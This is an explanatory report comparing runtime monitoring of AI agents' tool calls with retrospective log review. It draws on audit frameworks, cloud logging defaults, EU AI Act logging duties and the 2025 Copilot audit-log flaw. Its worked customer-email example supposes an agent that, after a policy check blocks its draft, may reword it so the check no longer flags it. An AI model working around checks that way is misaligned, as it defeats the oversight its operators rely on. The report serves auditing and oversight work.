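# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls and data access at runtime, compared with reviewing logs afterwards

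## What happens when an AI agent acts, and who records it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose actions and carry them out with tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, edit a file, query another company's service or send an email. A tool call is a structured request from the model to use one of these functions. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the last action, and may include dozens of tool calls made with an employee's credentials or a shared company account. If the agent mishandles data during a run, somebody has to find out what it read, what it changed and where the data went. A company can monitor the agent as it works or review the logs afterwards, but it is not obvious how much it can still learn from the logs.

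Agents have gained more power to change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which access and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, measured by downloads of the packages that contain the tools. Stein did not observe whether any agent called the downloaded tools, and the count excludes tools that companies build privately. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figure describes programmers' agents better than agents used in customer service.

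### The agent loop

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company now wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The position paper opens by claiming that in most deployed systems nobody could answer these questions with confidence, though this claim is not based on a measurement.

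The run begins when the employee types an instruction, such as to write to a customer about a late order. The agent software sends the instruction to the model with a list of the available tools. The model produces text and cannot run tools itself, so it returns a request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the request format for its Claude models, which consists of an identifier, the name of a tool and an input object with the arguments. In this example, the request might name a customer lookup and give a customer number. The software runs the lookup with the credential the company gave it, labels the returned record with the same identifier and sends it to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then requests a call to the outside service to send the email, and the software handles that request in the same way. Anthropic describes this process as a loop that the developer's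 application has to drive. After the email has been sent, the model returns an answer with no further tool request, and the loop ends.

Ordinary software therefore stands between the model's output and the action, and a company can record or refuse a call at that point. The exception is a tool that the model provider runs on its own servers, as Anthropic does with web search. Such a call is usually complete before the customer's software receives anything, so the customer can read the result but can't stop the call. The loop also means that the model's only information about the world is what the software sends back. A result that reads "email sent" is the software's report of an action, while the evidence that the message went out is in the mail service's records.

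### The Model Context Protocol

Many developers now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When its maintainers released a new version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though this figure doesn't measure how many tool calls agents make. Under MCP, the agent software acts as a host and opens a separate client for each server. Each server offers tools. To use one, the client sends a message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns content and an error flag.

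The Model Context Protocol is designed to isolate servers from one another. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server should not be able to read it or "see into" other servers. This helps protect privacy but makes investigation harder. In the customer example, the database server handles the lookup and the mail server sends the email, but neither has any evidence that the email used data from the lookup.

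The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions and their identifiers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server can no longer use the connection to relate one call to the next. The revision documents a convention for passing a shared trace identifier inside requests, which could restore that link where developers adopt it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers "MUST" validate inputs and enforce access controls, but a human "SHOULD" be able to deny tool calls and clients "SHOULD" log tool usage for audit. In standards language "should" marks a recommendation, so an application can follow the protocol without an approval step or a log.

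### Who holds which part of the record

Several parties are involved in the run that ended in the customer email, and each can record a different part of it. One of them, the gateway, is optional. It is a server through which a company routes its agents' tool calls so that the company can record or refuse them.

| Party | What it can record of the run | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The instruction, the tool list, each tool call the model requests, each result the software sends back | What the company's tools did when the software ran them |
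| Agent software | The whole conversation, the calls and results, any approval by the employee | What happened inside the database or the mail service |
| Gateway | The calls and results that pass through it | Calls that take another route; the model's text between calls |
| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections on the agent's machine | The purpose of a connection and, usually, the content of encrypted traffic |
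| Database | The account, the query, the time | Where the rows went next |
| Outside service | The query it received and the answer it gave | Which customer record prompted the query |
| Mail service | The sending account, the recipients, the time, the message | Where the text came from; whether a person or a program used the account |

To explain the disclosure, somebody has to connect a field in a customer record, held by the database, to a sentence in an email, held by the mail service. The agent software and the model provider are the most likely to hold both, but the agent software is also the component whose behavior is in question.

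Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company which runs a model for others can in principle see everything that goes in, but may choose not to store it out of respect for its users' privacy. Some cloud providers already offered business customers "no logging" terms, which in one case meant that the provider deleted logs after 72 hours. An investigator who starts work when the recipient complains may get to those logs before they are deleted, but one who starts after a regulator's letter probably won't.

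### Logs, traces and SIEMs

A log is a series of records that software writes as it runs, normally with a time on each. An audit log is a log in which a service records who did what to which resource, and which the operator keeps for security and compliance. The database and the mail service in the example may each have an audit log, with different formats and account names.

A trace is the linked record of one run. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation and points to the operation that caused it. The trace for the customer email would have a span for the whole run and, beneath it, spans for each request to the model, the database lookup, the outside query and the sending of the message. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and describes them as semi-structured. The tracing software sets the hierarchy and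 fields such as span type and model name, while the content (the user's question, the retrieved text, the model's messages) is mostly free text. The paper also warns that a detailed log may not provide sufficient evidence, since the details may be about the wrong things.

Larger organisations send many of their logs to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many sources and searches them for signs of attack. A SIEM can link the database's records to the mail service's only if both services logged the relevant events and forwarded them, and the records share a value to match on.

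### Three moments of oversight

The paper by Chan and colleagues is also an early example of distinguishing between monitoring agents as they act and reviewing their actions afterwards. They assessed three kinds of measure. Agent identifiers would show the other party in an interaction that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. The identifier could be a simple header on a request to a service. Real-time monitoring would let the company that runs an agent, or the provider of a tool, flag problematic behaviour and intervene as it occurs. Activity logs would keep certain inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace an incident afterwards.

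Monitoring in this sense can work without logs. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service whose filter deletes a harmful message at once, whether or not the service keeps a history of the chat. Because a monitor has to decide immediately, they think it is best suited to catching violations of clear rules, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or leaking sensitive information. Detecting slower harms requires records that outlast the agent. They give the example of a hiring agent whose bias might be hard to identify until someone looks at its work over a long period or across many companies.

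"Real time" oversight can happen before or after an action takes effect. An inline check allows, blocks or holds a tool call before it takes effect. In the customer example, only an inline check can keep the information inside the company. But a check on the mail tool alone may come too late if the query to the outside service has already carried customer data out.

Near-real-time detection is the analysis of records seconds to minutes after an action, while the run may still be going on. By then the email has gone, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) classes sending communications as irreversible, along with deleting data and initiating financial transactions. The security team can still stop the run, withdraw the credential and warn the recipient. How much harm these steps prevent depends on the detection delay, which is the time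 from an action to the moment when someone or something able to respond knows of it. With a delay of two minutes, they might spare most of the customers on a list of four hundred, but they help very little if the agent writes to only one. Delays in practice can be much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

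Retrospective review means examining stored records after the run has ended. It cannot change the run, but reviewers can determine whom the company must notify, which permission was too broad and who is responsible for the mistake. Chan and colleagues note that reviewers may also find new kinds of behaviour for a monitor to look for next time.

Since 2025 the argument has shifted towards intervening while the agent is running. The Partnership on AI, whose report has contributors from OpenAI, Microsoft and universities, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts execution or brings in a human. This covers both inline checks and near-real-time detection. The Partnership argues that the need for such monitoring rises with an action's stakes, its irreversibility and the freedom that the agent's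 design allows. The first two factors apply to the customer email. In July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen went further and wrote that the infrastructure to monitor agents at scale does not yet exist in any mature form. Srikumar is also the first-named author of the Partnership's report, so the two sources are not independent. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite Stein's 27% and 65% as measures of agents' tool use without mentioning that the figures are based on downloads.

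They argue, however, that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call of a bank's customer-onboarding agents would be impractical, and that the data is spread across parties who do not share it. They want companies to monitor high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly, and they point to network security, where engineers learned to log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but poorly for a run of four or five tool calls, where the missing record may be the one that explains the email. They respond to the objection that companies should constrain agents with sandboxes and capability limits instead of watching them by arguing that constraints work only against failures somebody predicted.

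Reviewing logs afterwards may still work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically and in detail, which arguably makes an agent's actions easier to follow than a human agent's. A good enough log might then hold everything a live observer could have seen. But the Partnership on AI reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need. Nian and colleagues write that an investigator can combine the surviving evidence from several systems but cannot recreate evidence that never existed.

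The choice between monitoring an agent at runtime and reviewing its logs afterwards therefore depends on which facts would be lost if nobody recorded them during the run. For the customer email, these might include a draft that the agent discarded, the answer that the outside service gave that afternoon, and the contents of a customer record that an employee has since corrected.

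## What must a record contain before a run can be reconstructed?

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, works out what evidence a record needs from the verdict an investigator has to reach. That verdict has five parts: the action in question, the context in which the agent took it, a finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, the person or component responsible, and a guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each part depends on a different property of the record, and a log can be strong on some properties and useless on others. For example, a complete list of the agent's tool calls would not establish whether the customer email broke a rule or who was responsible for it.

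### The five conditions

*Action recoverability* concerns what the agent did, and covers only actions that matter to the company's policies, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to another agent. It excludes the model's internal states. Nian and colleagues measure it in two ways. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity is the share of required fields recorded for each action that appears, averaged across those actions. The required fields are the minimum needed to reconstruct the action's effect on the world. If the only entry for each lookup is "database tool called", with no query or result, coverage is perfect but fidelity is almost zero.

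*Lifecycle coverage* measures context as the share of a run's stretches whose existence and phase an investigator could infer from the record. A stretch is a series of consecutive steps in the same phase, such as drafting or waiting for approval. A second measure, gap burden, is the total length of the missing stretches. It is needed because a record that covers nine stretches in ten might lack a single step or a thousand.

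*Policy checkability* is whether an investigator can tell from the record if the company's rules were complied with or violated. Its measure, policy decidability, is the share of rules for which this is possible; the rest are undecidable. The framework handles only structural rules, meaning those that a program could check, such as "the employee must approve each message before the agent sends it". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires a judgement about meaning, and the framework leaves such rules as an open problem. This is a large exclusion for the customer email, since the recipient complained about a disclosure. The company can use the framework to check whether its procedures were followed, but somebody still has to read the email and decide whether it disclosed too much.

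*Responsibility attribution* means identifying who was behind an action. Every action has a chain leading from the component that carried it out back to the person who set it in motion. For the email, the chain runs from the mail tool to the agent to the employee. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record holds the whole chain. The count starts at the executing end and stops at the first missing link, so if a log names the tool and the employee but omits the agent between them, only the tool counts.

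*Evidence integrity* is whether people can trust the record. The paper ranks records on four levels, from weakest to strongest: logs that anyone with access can change unnoticed, logs that accept only additions, records with cryptographic links, and records with signatures. The other conditions depend on this one, because even a detailed log proves little if a suspect could have edited it. A company can't fix this later. If it signs its log the day after a complaint, the signature protects the log only from then on, and someone could already have changed it.

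The company chooses a minimum for each measure, and a run counts as auditable if its record meets them all. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the minimums, and there is no empirical basis yet for saying that a coverage of 0.9 is safe and 0.8 is not. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system and carried an audit through to a verdict. They also have no formal proof that five conditions are enough. They consider adding timeliness and interpretability but argue that the existing measures already cover both, and they treat privacy as a limit on how a company may collect evidence. The framework is best read as a carefully argued checklist that a company can use to find what its log lacks.

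### Reconstructing the customer email

Suppose the run behind the customer email contained ten relevant actions, and the company's log has an entry for each successful tool call. Suppose also that an investigator needs five fields for each action: the tool, arguments, result, time and account. The log never stores results, and it also omits the arguments for database lookups.

| | What happened | In the log? | Required fields present |
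|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the customer's record | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | The agent queries the delivery company's service | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | The agent saves a draft email | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | The agent tries to send the draft and a policy check blocks it | No | |
| 6 | The agent saves a revised draft | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | The employee approves the revised draft | No | |
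| 8 | The agent sends the email | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| 9 | The agent adds a note to the customer's record | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | The agent marks the order as followed up | Yes | 4 of 5 |

Eight of the ten actions appear in the log, so action coverage is 0.8. Those eight actions require 40 fields and the log contains 30 of them, so record fidelity is 0.75. Dividing the totals works here because every action requires the same number of fields. Otherwise, one has to calculate each action's share and average them. Fidelity excludes the two actions missing from the log. If they also required five fields each, the company would have 30 of the 50 fields it needed, or 60%, which is lower than either score.

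The scores also weight every field equally, although some fields matter more to an investigator. The company can read the text of the email in this log because the text was an argument of the call that sent it. It cannot tell which customer's record the agent opened or what the record contained at the time, because the log lacks the lookup's arguments and result. If the complaint arose because the agent opened the wrong customer's record and copied a line from it into the email, the evidence would be in those two of the ten missing fields, and a log with a fidelity of 0.95 could lack them too.

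Attribution completeness is lower, at zero, if the account field always shows a shared company account. Each of the eight recorded actions can then be traced from the tool to the agent but not to the employee, even though the account field is always filled in.

The log omits the blocked attempt and the retry. It shows two lookups, an outside query, two saved drafts, a sent email and two updates, in that order, which looks like an agent that polished its wording and then did as the employee asked. Nian and colleagues use a similar case to argue for lifecycle coverage, because without the block, the retry and the approval, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the policy. The agent may have removed the sentence that the check flagged, as the company would want, or reworded it so that the check no longer detected it. Comparing the two drafts in the log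 would show which happened, but nothing in the log gives an investigator a reason to compare them.

By the paper's measure, the run has seven stretches: reading, drafting, the blocked attempt, revising, approval, sending and updating. At most five of them appear in the log, so lifecycle coverage is about 0.71 and the gap burden is two steps. Coverage might be lower, because without the blocked attempt between them, drafting and revising look like a single stretch.

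To avoid this, the software has to record every attempt, its outcome, and the reason for any refusal. Even then, if a log contains no approval, either nobody approved the message or nobody recorded the approval, and an investigator cannot tell which from lifecycle coverage alone. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own measure. They suggest that software might write an explicit marker when a phase begins and ends, but they treat the problem as unsolved. A related difficulty is that a trace normally shows what each step did but not which earlier results it relied on. Even with a full log of the customer email, an investigator would have to infer that a given sentence came from a given lookup.

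### When a rule cannot be decided

The company required an employee to approve each message before the agent sent it. To check whether the agent followed this rule, an investigator has to know whether an employee approved this message, and when. The log records the sending time but has no field for approval, so the company cannot determine whether the agent broke the rule.

Nian and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 1, which states that a structural rule is undecidable from a run's record if a field it requires is missing from the record of every step that could help to decide it. Here, those steps are the sending of messages and any approvals.

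By definition, an investigator can tell whether a rule was followed only if the fields recorded for the relevant steps together include every field the rule requires. If a required field is missing from all of those steps, the investigator can't tell, no matter how many events were logged. For example, a company might log a million tool calls, but if its log format has no field for approvals, an investigator can't use those logs to check a rule that requires approval.

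The result follows mostly from the definition of a required field, and the paper acknowledges that it is not deep. The proposition holds only for fields without which an investigator can find neither compliance nor a violation. Suppose a rule requires both that the employee approve the message and that the recipient be the customer named on the order. A log that showed the wrong recipient would establish a violation even if it had no approval field. A rule may also remain undecidable when every field is present somewhere in the log. The log might contain an approval for another message that the agent drafted that afternoon, so the investigator would need an identifier that ties the approval to the message in question.

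The proposition also applies only to one particular record, which matters for the common claim that logs "cannot" reconstruct a multi-step run. The employee may have approved the draft by pressing a button in a chat application, and the chat service's audit log might show who pressed it and when. Once the investigator adds that log to the record, there are more fields to work with and the rule may have an answer. In an appendix on the limits of recovery, Nian and colleagues treat a field as unrecoverable only if it is absent from every entry and has left no trace in the surviving content. The impossibility result therefore covers only the questions that a given log can't answer, and someone else's log might still answer them.

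Even if the investigator obtains that log in time, its entries may be hard to match to the run. If the employee approved three messages within a minute, the timestamps alone won't show which approval belongs to which message. *Auditable Agents* lists another open problem, which is how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record. Recording the approval as it happens is far easier, and Aegis, a firewall from the same team, does this as a by-product of holding calls for review.

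### Tracing an agent's text without logs

Sometimes an auditor can't get the logs and has only the final text, for instance because somebody pasted an agent's answer into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the auditor could still work out which agent wrote which part. Its method, implicit execution tracing, is a form of watermarking for systems in which several agents contribute to one text.

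A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every candidate for the next token, and the software picks one with odds that depend on the scores. Implicit execution tracing gives each agent its own secret key. The key and the preceding token determine a small adjustment to the scores, which makes some candidates slightly more likely and others slightly less. The effect on any one token is negligible, but over a passage the agent picks the favoured candidates often enough for somebody with the key to detect the pattern. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, the adjustment made no significant difference to the model's accuracy.

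The auditor holds a registry of every agent's key. Software slides a 64-token window along the text and measures how well the tokens in it match each key. It treats each place where the best match changes as a boundary between two agents' writing, and assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits best.

Nian, Cao and colleagues tested this method on groups of four, five and six agents, which passed work along a chain, around a central agent or down a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. The method credited between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models, which had to guess from the text, stayed below 33%. Two earlier watermarking schemes, adapted so that each agent had a key, came much closer, at between 74.4% and 84.2%. So did a statistical model that used no embedded signal and matched the text against a prototype of each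 agent's writing, at between 72.9% and 76.6%. The embedded signal therefore improved on that model by between 5 and 12 percentage points.

A second experiment tested the harder task of identifying which agent was to blame. It used a public collection of failed multi-agent runs in which annotators had marked the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. An evaluating model read each transcript and named the responsible agent, under three procedures. When the researchers removed the agents' identities, the model named the right agent in 0 to 4.17% of cases without the tracing signals and in 21.51 to 24.45% with them.

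The gap is so large because the researchers had replaced every agent's name with the same generic label, which left the model almost no way to name the right agent without the signals. A comparison with intact transcripts is more informative. On those, the same model picked the right agent in 35 to 54% of cases without tracing, and tracing recovers about half of that already modest accuracy when the names are removed. Finding the step that caused the failure was harder still, with success rates between 4 and 15% with the names removed. A company could use such a result to decide where to look next, but assigning liability with a method that names the wrong agent three times out of four would be reckless.

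The signal survives ordinary handling fairly well. Blanking out names and email addresses changed little. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about 5 points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal, and they assume that every agent applies its key honestly.

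This is the most optimistic evidence in *Auditable Agents* about recovering a run without logs, but it too depends on preparation. Somebody has to issue the keys, keep the registry and alter the token scores while the model writes. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't alter those scores itself, and nobody can add the signal after a complaint. The auditor can also recover only authorship. The email's wording might reveal that the drafting agent wrote a sentence and a second agent revised it, but not which database record either agent read or whether the employee approved the result. Nian and colleagues therefore mark this kind of recovery as no help with policy checks or the integrity of the record.

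Tool calls are a poor place for a watermark. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' actions, points out that software turns the agent's decision into a structured record and discards most of the tokens that would have held the watermark. A customer lookup consists of a tool's name and a customer number, which leaves little room for variation. Often only one tool makes sense, so a watermark that changed the choice would harm the task. Researchers have begun to embed identifiers in the agent's choice of actions rather than in its tokens, but this also has to be set up before the run. *TRACE* adds that a firm that resells access to an agent may be entitled to store and edit the log that an auditor would check for the watermark.

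### What the EU requires companies to log

If reconstruction depends on what a company decided beforehand to record, the law could require certain records. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly AI systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that writes to customers about late orders probably belongs to neither group, so the company in the example would have no logging duty under these provisions. The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues worried about would probably be covered.

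Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page). The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

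For most systems, Article 12 states only these purposes. It does not mention tool arguments, results, refused attempts, approvals, delegation or protection against later changes. Providers must work out which fields the purposes imply, and one that records too few could find years later that its logs can't show whether an important rule was followed. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item is the kind of approval field that was missing from the log of the customer email, so legislators saw the need for one where the Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

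How much Article 12 requires for agents is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't meet the Article's requirements when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, none of which appears in a log of system events. The argument fits the case of the vanished approval well. But it is one interpretation of the Article, and a provider could reply that the text requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and leaves the details open.

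Keeping the logs is a separate duty. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up text of the amended EU AI Act. In that text, Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Article 26, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep logs for at least six months and to monitor the system's operation. Both retention duties cover only logs under the party's own control. If an agent's record is scattered across a model provider, a database and a mail service, that condition could exclude much of the evidence.

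Six months is long enough for most complaints to arrive, but it may be too short for slow harms such as the hiring agent's bias to show. Keeping logs longer creates a privacy problem, because a log with full arguments and results is also a second copy of the customer database. Data protection law takes precedence over Article 19 on this point, and Nian and colleagues admit that they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed audit records with rules requiring companies to collect as little personal data as possible.

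None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legislators said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the Commission to add matching requirements, including those on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

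The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already in use. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Many providers may lose this exemption quickly because agents often get new models and tools. But a recruitment agent that reaches the market in November 2027 and stays unchanged could operate for years without the logs that Article 12 describes.

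## Why do the logs that organisations already keep fall short?

Companies that sell monitoring tools often claim that stored logs can't show what an agent did. According to Obsidian Security's *Real-Time AI Agent Tool Execution Monitoring* (2026), a company that reviews logs afterwards can see that an agent ran but "cannot reconstruct" the sequence of its tool calls or trace the data that those calls moved. Obsidian sells the continuous capture that it recommends instead.

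Obsidian's reasons are weaker than its claim. It correctly points out that the tools inside an MCP server, the order of the calls and the data they return do not appear in any configuration file, but this does not show that they are missing from logs. Obsidian also says that security teams take days to piece a run together from several platforms' logs and still get an incomplete picture. That would make the task slow and unreliable, but not impossible. Obsidian's own product does not intercept tool calls. It collects events through the platforms' programming interfaces and webhooks (messages that a service sends automatically when something happens), so it probably can't capture details that a platform doesn't report.

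Much therefore depends on what the platforms record. Under the default settings of 2026, that is often very little.

### Reads that cloud services do not log by default

CloudTrail, the service that records activity in a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, separates management events from data events. Management events are changes to the system, such as creating a database. Data events are operations on what the system holds, such as opening a stored file, changing an item in a database table or running a function. CloudTrail logs management events by default but logs no data events until the customer selects them and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Calls through AWS's gateway for agents are also data events.

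If the company in the customer email example kept its customer records in an AWS database table, CloudTrail's default log would record the deletion of the whole table, but not the lookup or the note that the agent added afterwards. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for any storage that holds sensitive data, because investigators need to see access to individual records.

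Google Cloud makes a similar distinction, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. It always logs configuration changes, and customers can't turn those logs off. Its Data Access logs, which cover reading, creating and modifying customers' data, are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data warehouse. Google also runs MCP servers so that agents can use its services, and their Data Access logs are also off by default "because they can be quite large". A customer who wants them has to enable the DATA_READ log type for "Google Cloud MCP servers".

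In its announcement of more than 50 such servers, Google Cloud promises that tracing and audit logs will help customers perform forensic audits of agents' actions. This is also a vendor claim, and it contradicts Obsidian's. Google's claim may well be right for customers who enabled the logs before the run, but Obsidian's description is more accurate for those who kept the defaults.

### Entries without arguments, results or text

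Even when a service logs an operation, it may leave out what the operation involved. CloudTrail by default records calls to the models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* contains the account, time, network address and model name, but it has no prompt and its response field is empty. When the model streams its answer, CloudTrail adds a second entry with token counts, which in AWS's example are 18,694 in and 356 out. An investigator could tell from these counts that the model received a long text and wrote a short one, but not what either text contained.

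Bedrock has a separate feature, model invocation logging, that stores full requests and responses but is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. This may be the most valuable setting in the account for an agent. Because the agent software resends the conversation at each step, the logs show which tool calls the model generated, their arguments and order, and the results returned. An investigator with these logs could answer most of the questions that Obsidian considers unanswerable, although the logs would show only what the software returned to the model about each action.

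The feature covers only one of the addresses at which Bedrock accepts calls, bedrock-runtime, and misses calls to another, bedrock-mantle. Each log entry holds up to 100 KB of a request or response, and AWS puts anything larger in a separate storage location if the customer has provided one. Because an agent's conversation grows with every step, requests at the end of a long run are the most likely to exceed the limit.

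Logs can also omit refusals. Bedrock's guardrails are filters that check prompts and responses for content such as personal information. CloudTrail would record that a guardrail had blocked the first draft of the customer email only if the company had chosen to log guardrail data events. If several guardrails had checked the draft, the entry would list their findings without identifying which guardrail made each one.

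In an organisation that has auditing enabled, each conversation with Microsoft 365 Copilot by default leaves an audit record of the user, the time and the files that Copilot opened. Microsoft's list of fields for this record includes an identifier for each prompt and response but not the text. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log holds the transcript's identifier but not the transcript, which is stored elsewhere. It also says that some channels for reaching these agents are "excluded from logging".

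Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log contains the text of prompts and responses. According to its guidance on protecting Microsoft 365 Copilot, the log captures both, and a separate tool, activity explorer, can display them. Most likely, the text is stored in Microsoft's systems but not in the audit record, so a company that exports only its audit records to a SIEM would not get the conversations.

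| Record | Default in 2026 | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: access to single files and database items | Off | Select data events in CloudTrail |
| AWS: calls to an agent built on Bedrock | Off | Select data events in CloudTrail |
| AWS: calls to a Bedrock model | On, without prompt or response | Turn on model invocation logging |
| Google Cloud: access to customer data | Off, except in BigQuery | Enable Data Access logs |
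| Google Cloud: calls to its MCP servers | Off | Enable DATA_READ for those servers |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: conversations and files opened | On with auditing, without the text | Retrieve the text from a separate store |
| Microsoft: use of other companies' AI applications | Off | Turn on pay-as-you-go billing |

### The Copilot audit-log flaw of 2025

A log can also omit information that its documentation says it includes. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that access.

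Korman reported it to Microsoft the same day. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is his account of what followed. He had discovered by accident that the log was unreliable, while testing a product against it. He then established that a user could also cause the omission deliberately, so a dishonest employee could read files through Copilot without leaving the usual evidence.

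Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes audit events with some of their contents missing. If the second description is right, an investigator would have seen that somebody used Copilot but not which file it read. Obsidian says something very similar about logs in general.

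Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August, and on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. It also declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. According to Korman, Microsoft said that it would apply the fix automatically, so customers did not need to act, and that it had classed the flaw as "important", below the "critical" level at which it issues CVE numbers for cloud services. Korman accepts that this fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

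Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the software, since customers had nothing to install, but it doesn't cover the records they already held. A company that had cleared an employee after searching the log in June 2025 might have wanted to look again, but it had no way of knowing that it should. The gap may also date back to at least August 2024, when Michael Bargury, a founder of an AI start-up, described the logging errors at a security conference, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

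Nobody has published a count of the affected records, so Korman's view that any company using Copilot before 18 August probably has an incomplete log is an informed guess. Pistachio sells security products, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* is based only on Korman's post. Korman could not recover his first example because Copilot had shortened the conversation in his chat history.

Live monitoring would not necessarily have helped, because a tool that received the same events from Microsoft as they happened would still not have received the file names.

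A second gap opened soon afterwards. Katie Knowles of Datadog, another seller of monitoring tools, found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025 Copilot Studio did not log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication. Microsoft's documentation lists such changes among the events logged by default. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) presents the gap as a reason to verify what a service logs.

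### Records that expire or that sampling discards

Microsoft keeps most audit records for 180 days by default. For users with its more expensive E5 licence, it keeps records from its email, file storage and identity services for a year, but this excludes Copilot's records. If an employee with an E5 licence opens a file in SharePoint, the record lasts a year, but if they ask Copilot to read the file, the record lasts 180 days because, as Korman notes, the access appears only as a Copilot interaction.

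A company can choose longer periods, up to ten years with an additional licence, but a new retention policy does not change the expiry date of records that Microsoft has already stored. A company that receives a complaint in the fifth month therefore has to export the relevant records to keep them. The default would also be slightly too short for a company that had to keep these logs for six months under the EU's AI Act, because six months is at least 181 days.

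The text of a conversation can disappear before the audit record does. Copilot Studio customers can set the retention period for prompts and responses to zero days, perhaps for good privacy reasons, which leaves the audit log with the identifier of a transcript that no longer exists.

To save money, a company may configure its tracing software to keep only a sample of traces, which loses records at the moment of collection. If the software keeps one run in ten, chosen at random when the run starts, there is a 90% chance that it won't keep the trace of the customer email. Choosing at the end of the run lets the software keep every run that produced an error, but an agent that discloses personal information in a successfully delivered email produces no error. Sampling individual calls is worse, because if the software kept each call with a probability of one half, it would keep all ten relevant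 actions of the email run only about once in a thousand runs.

### Logs that share no run identifier

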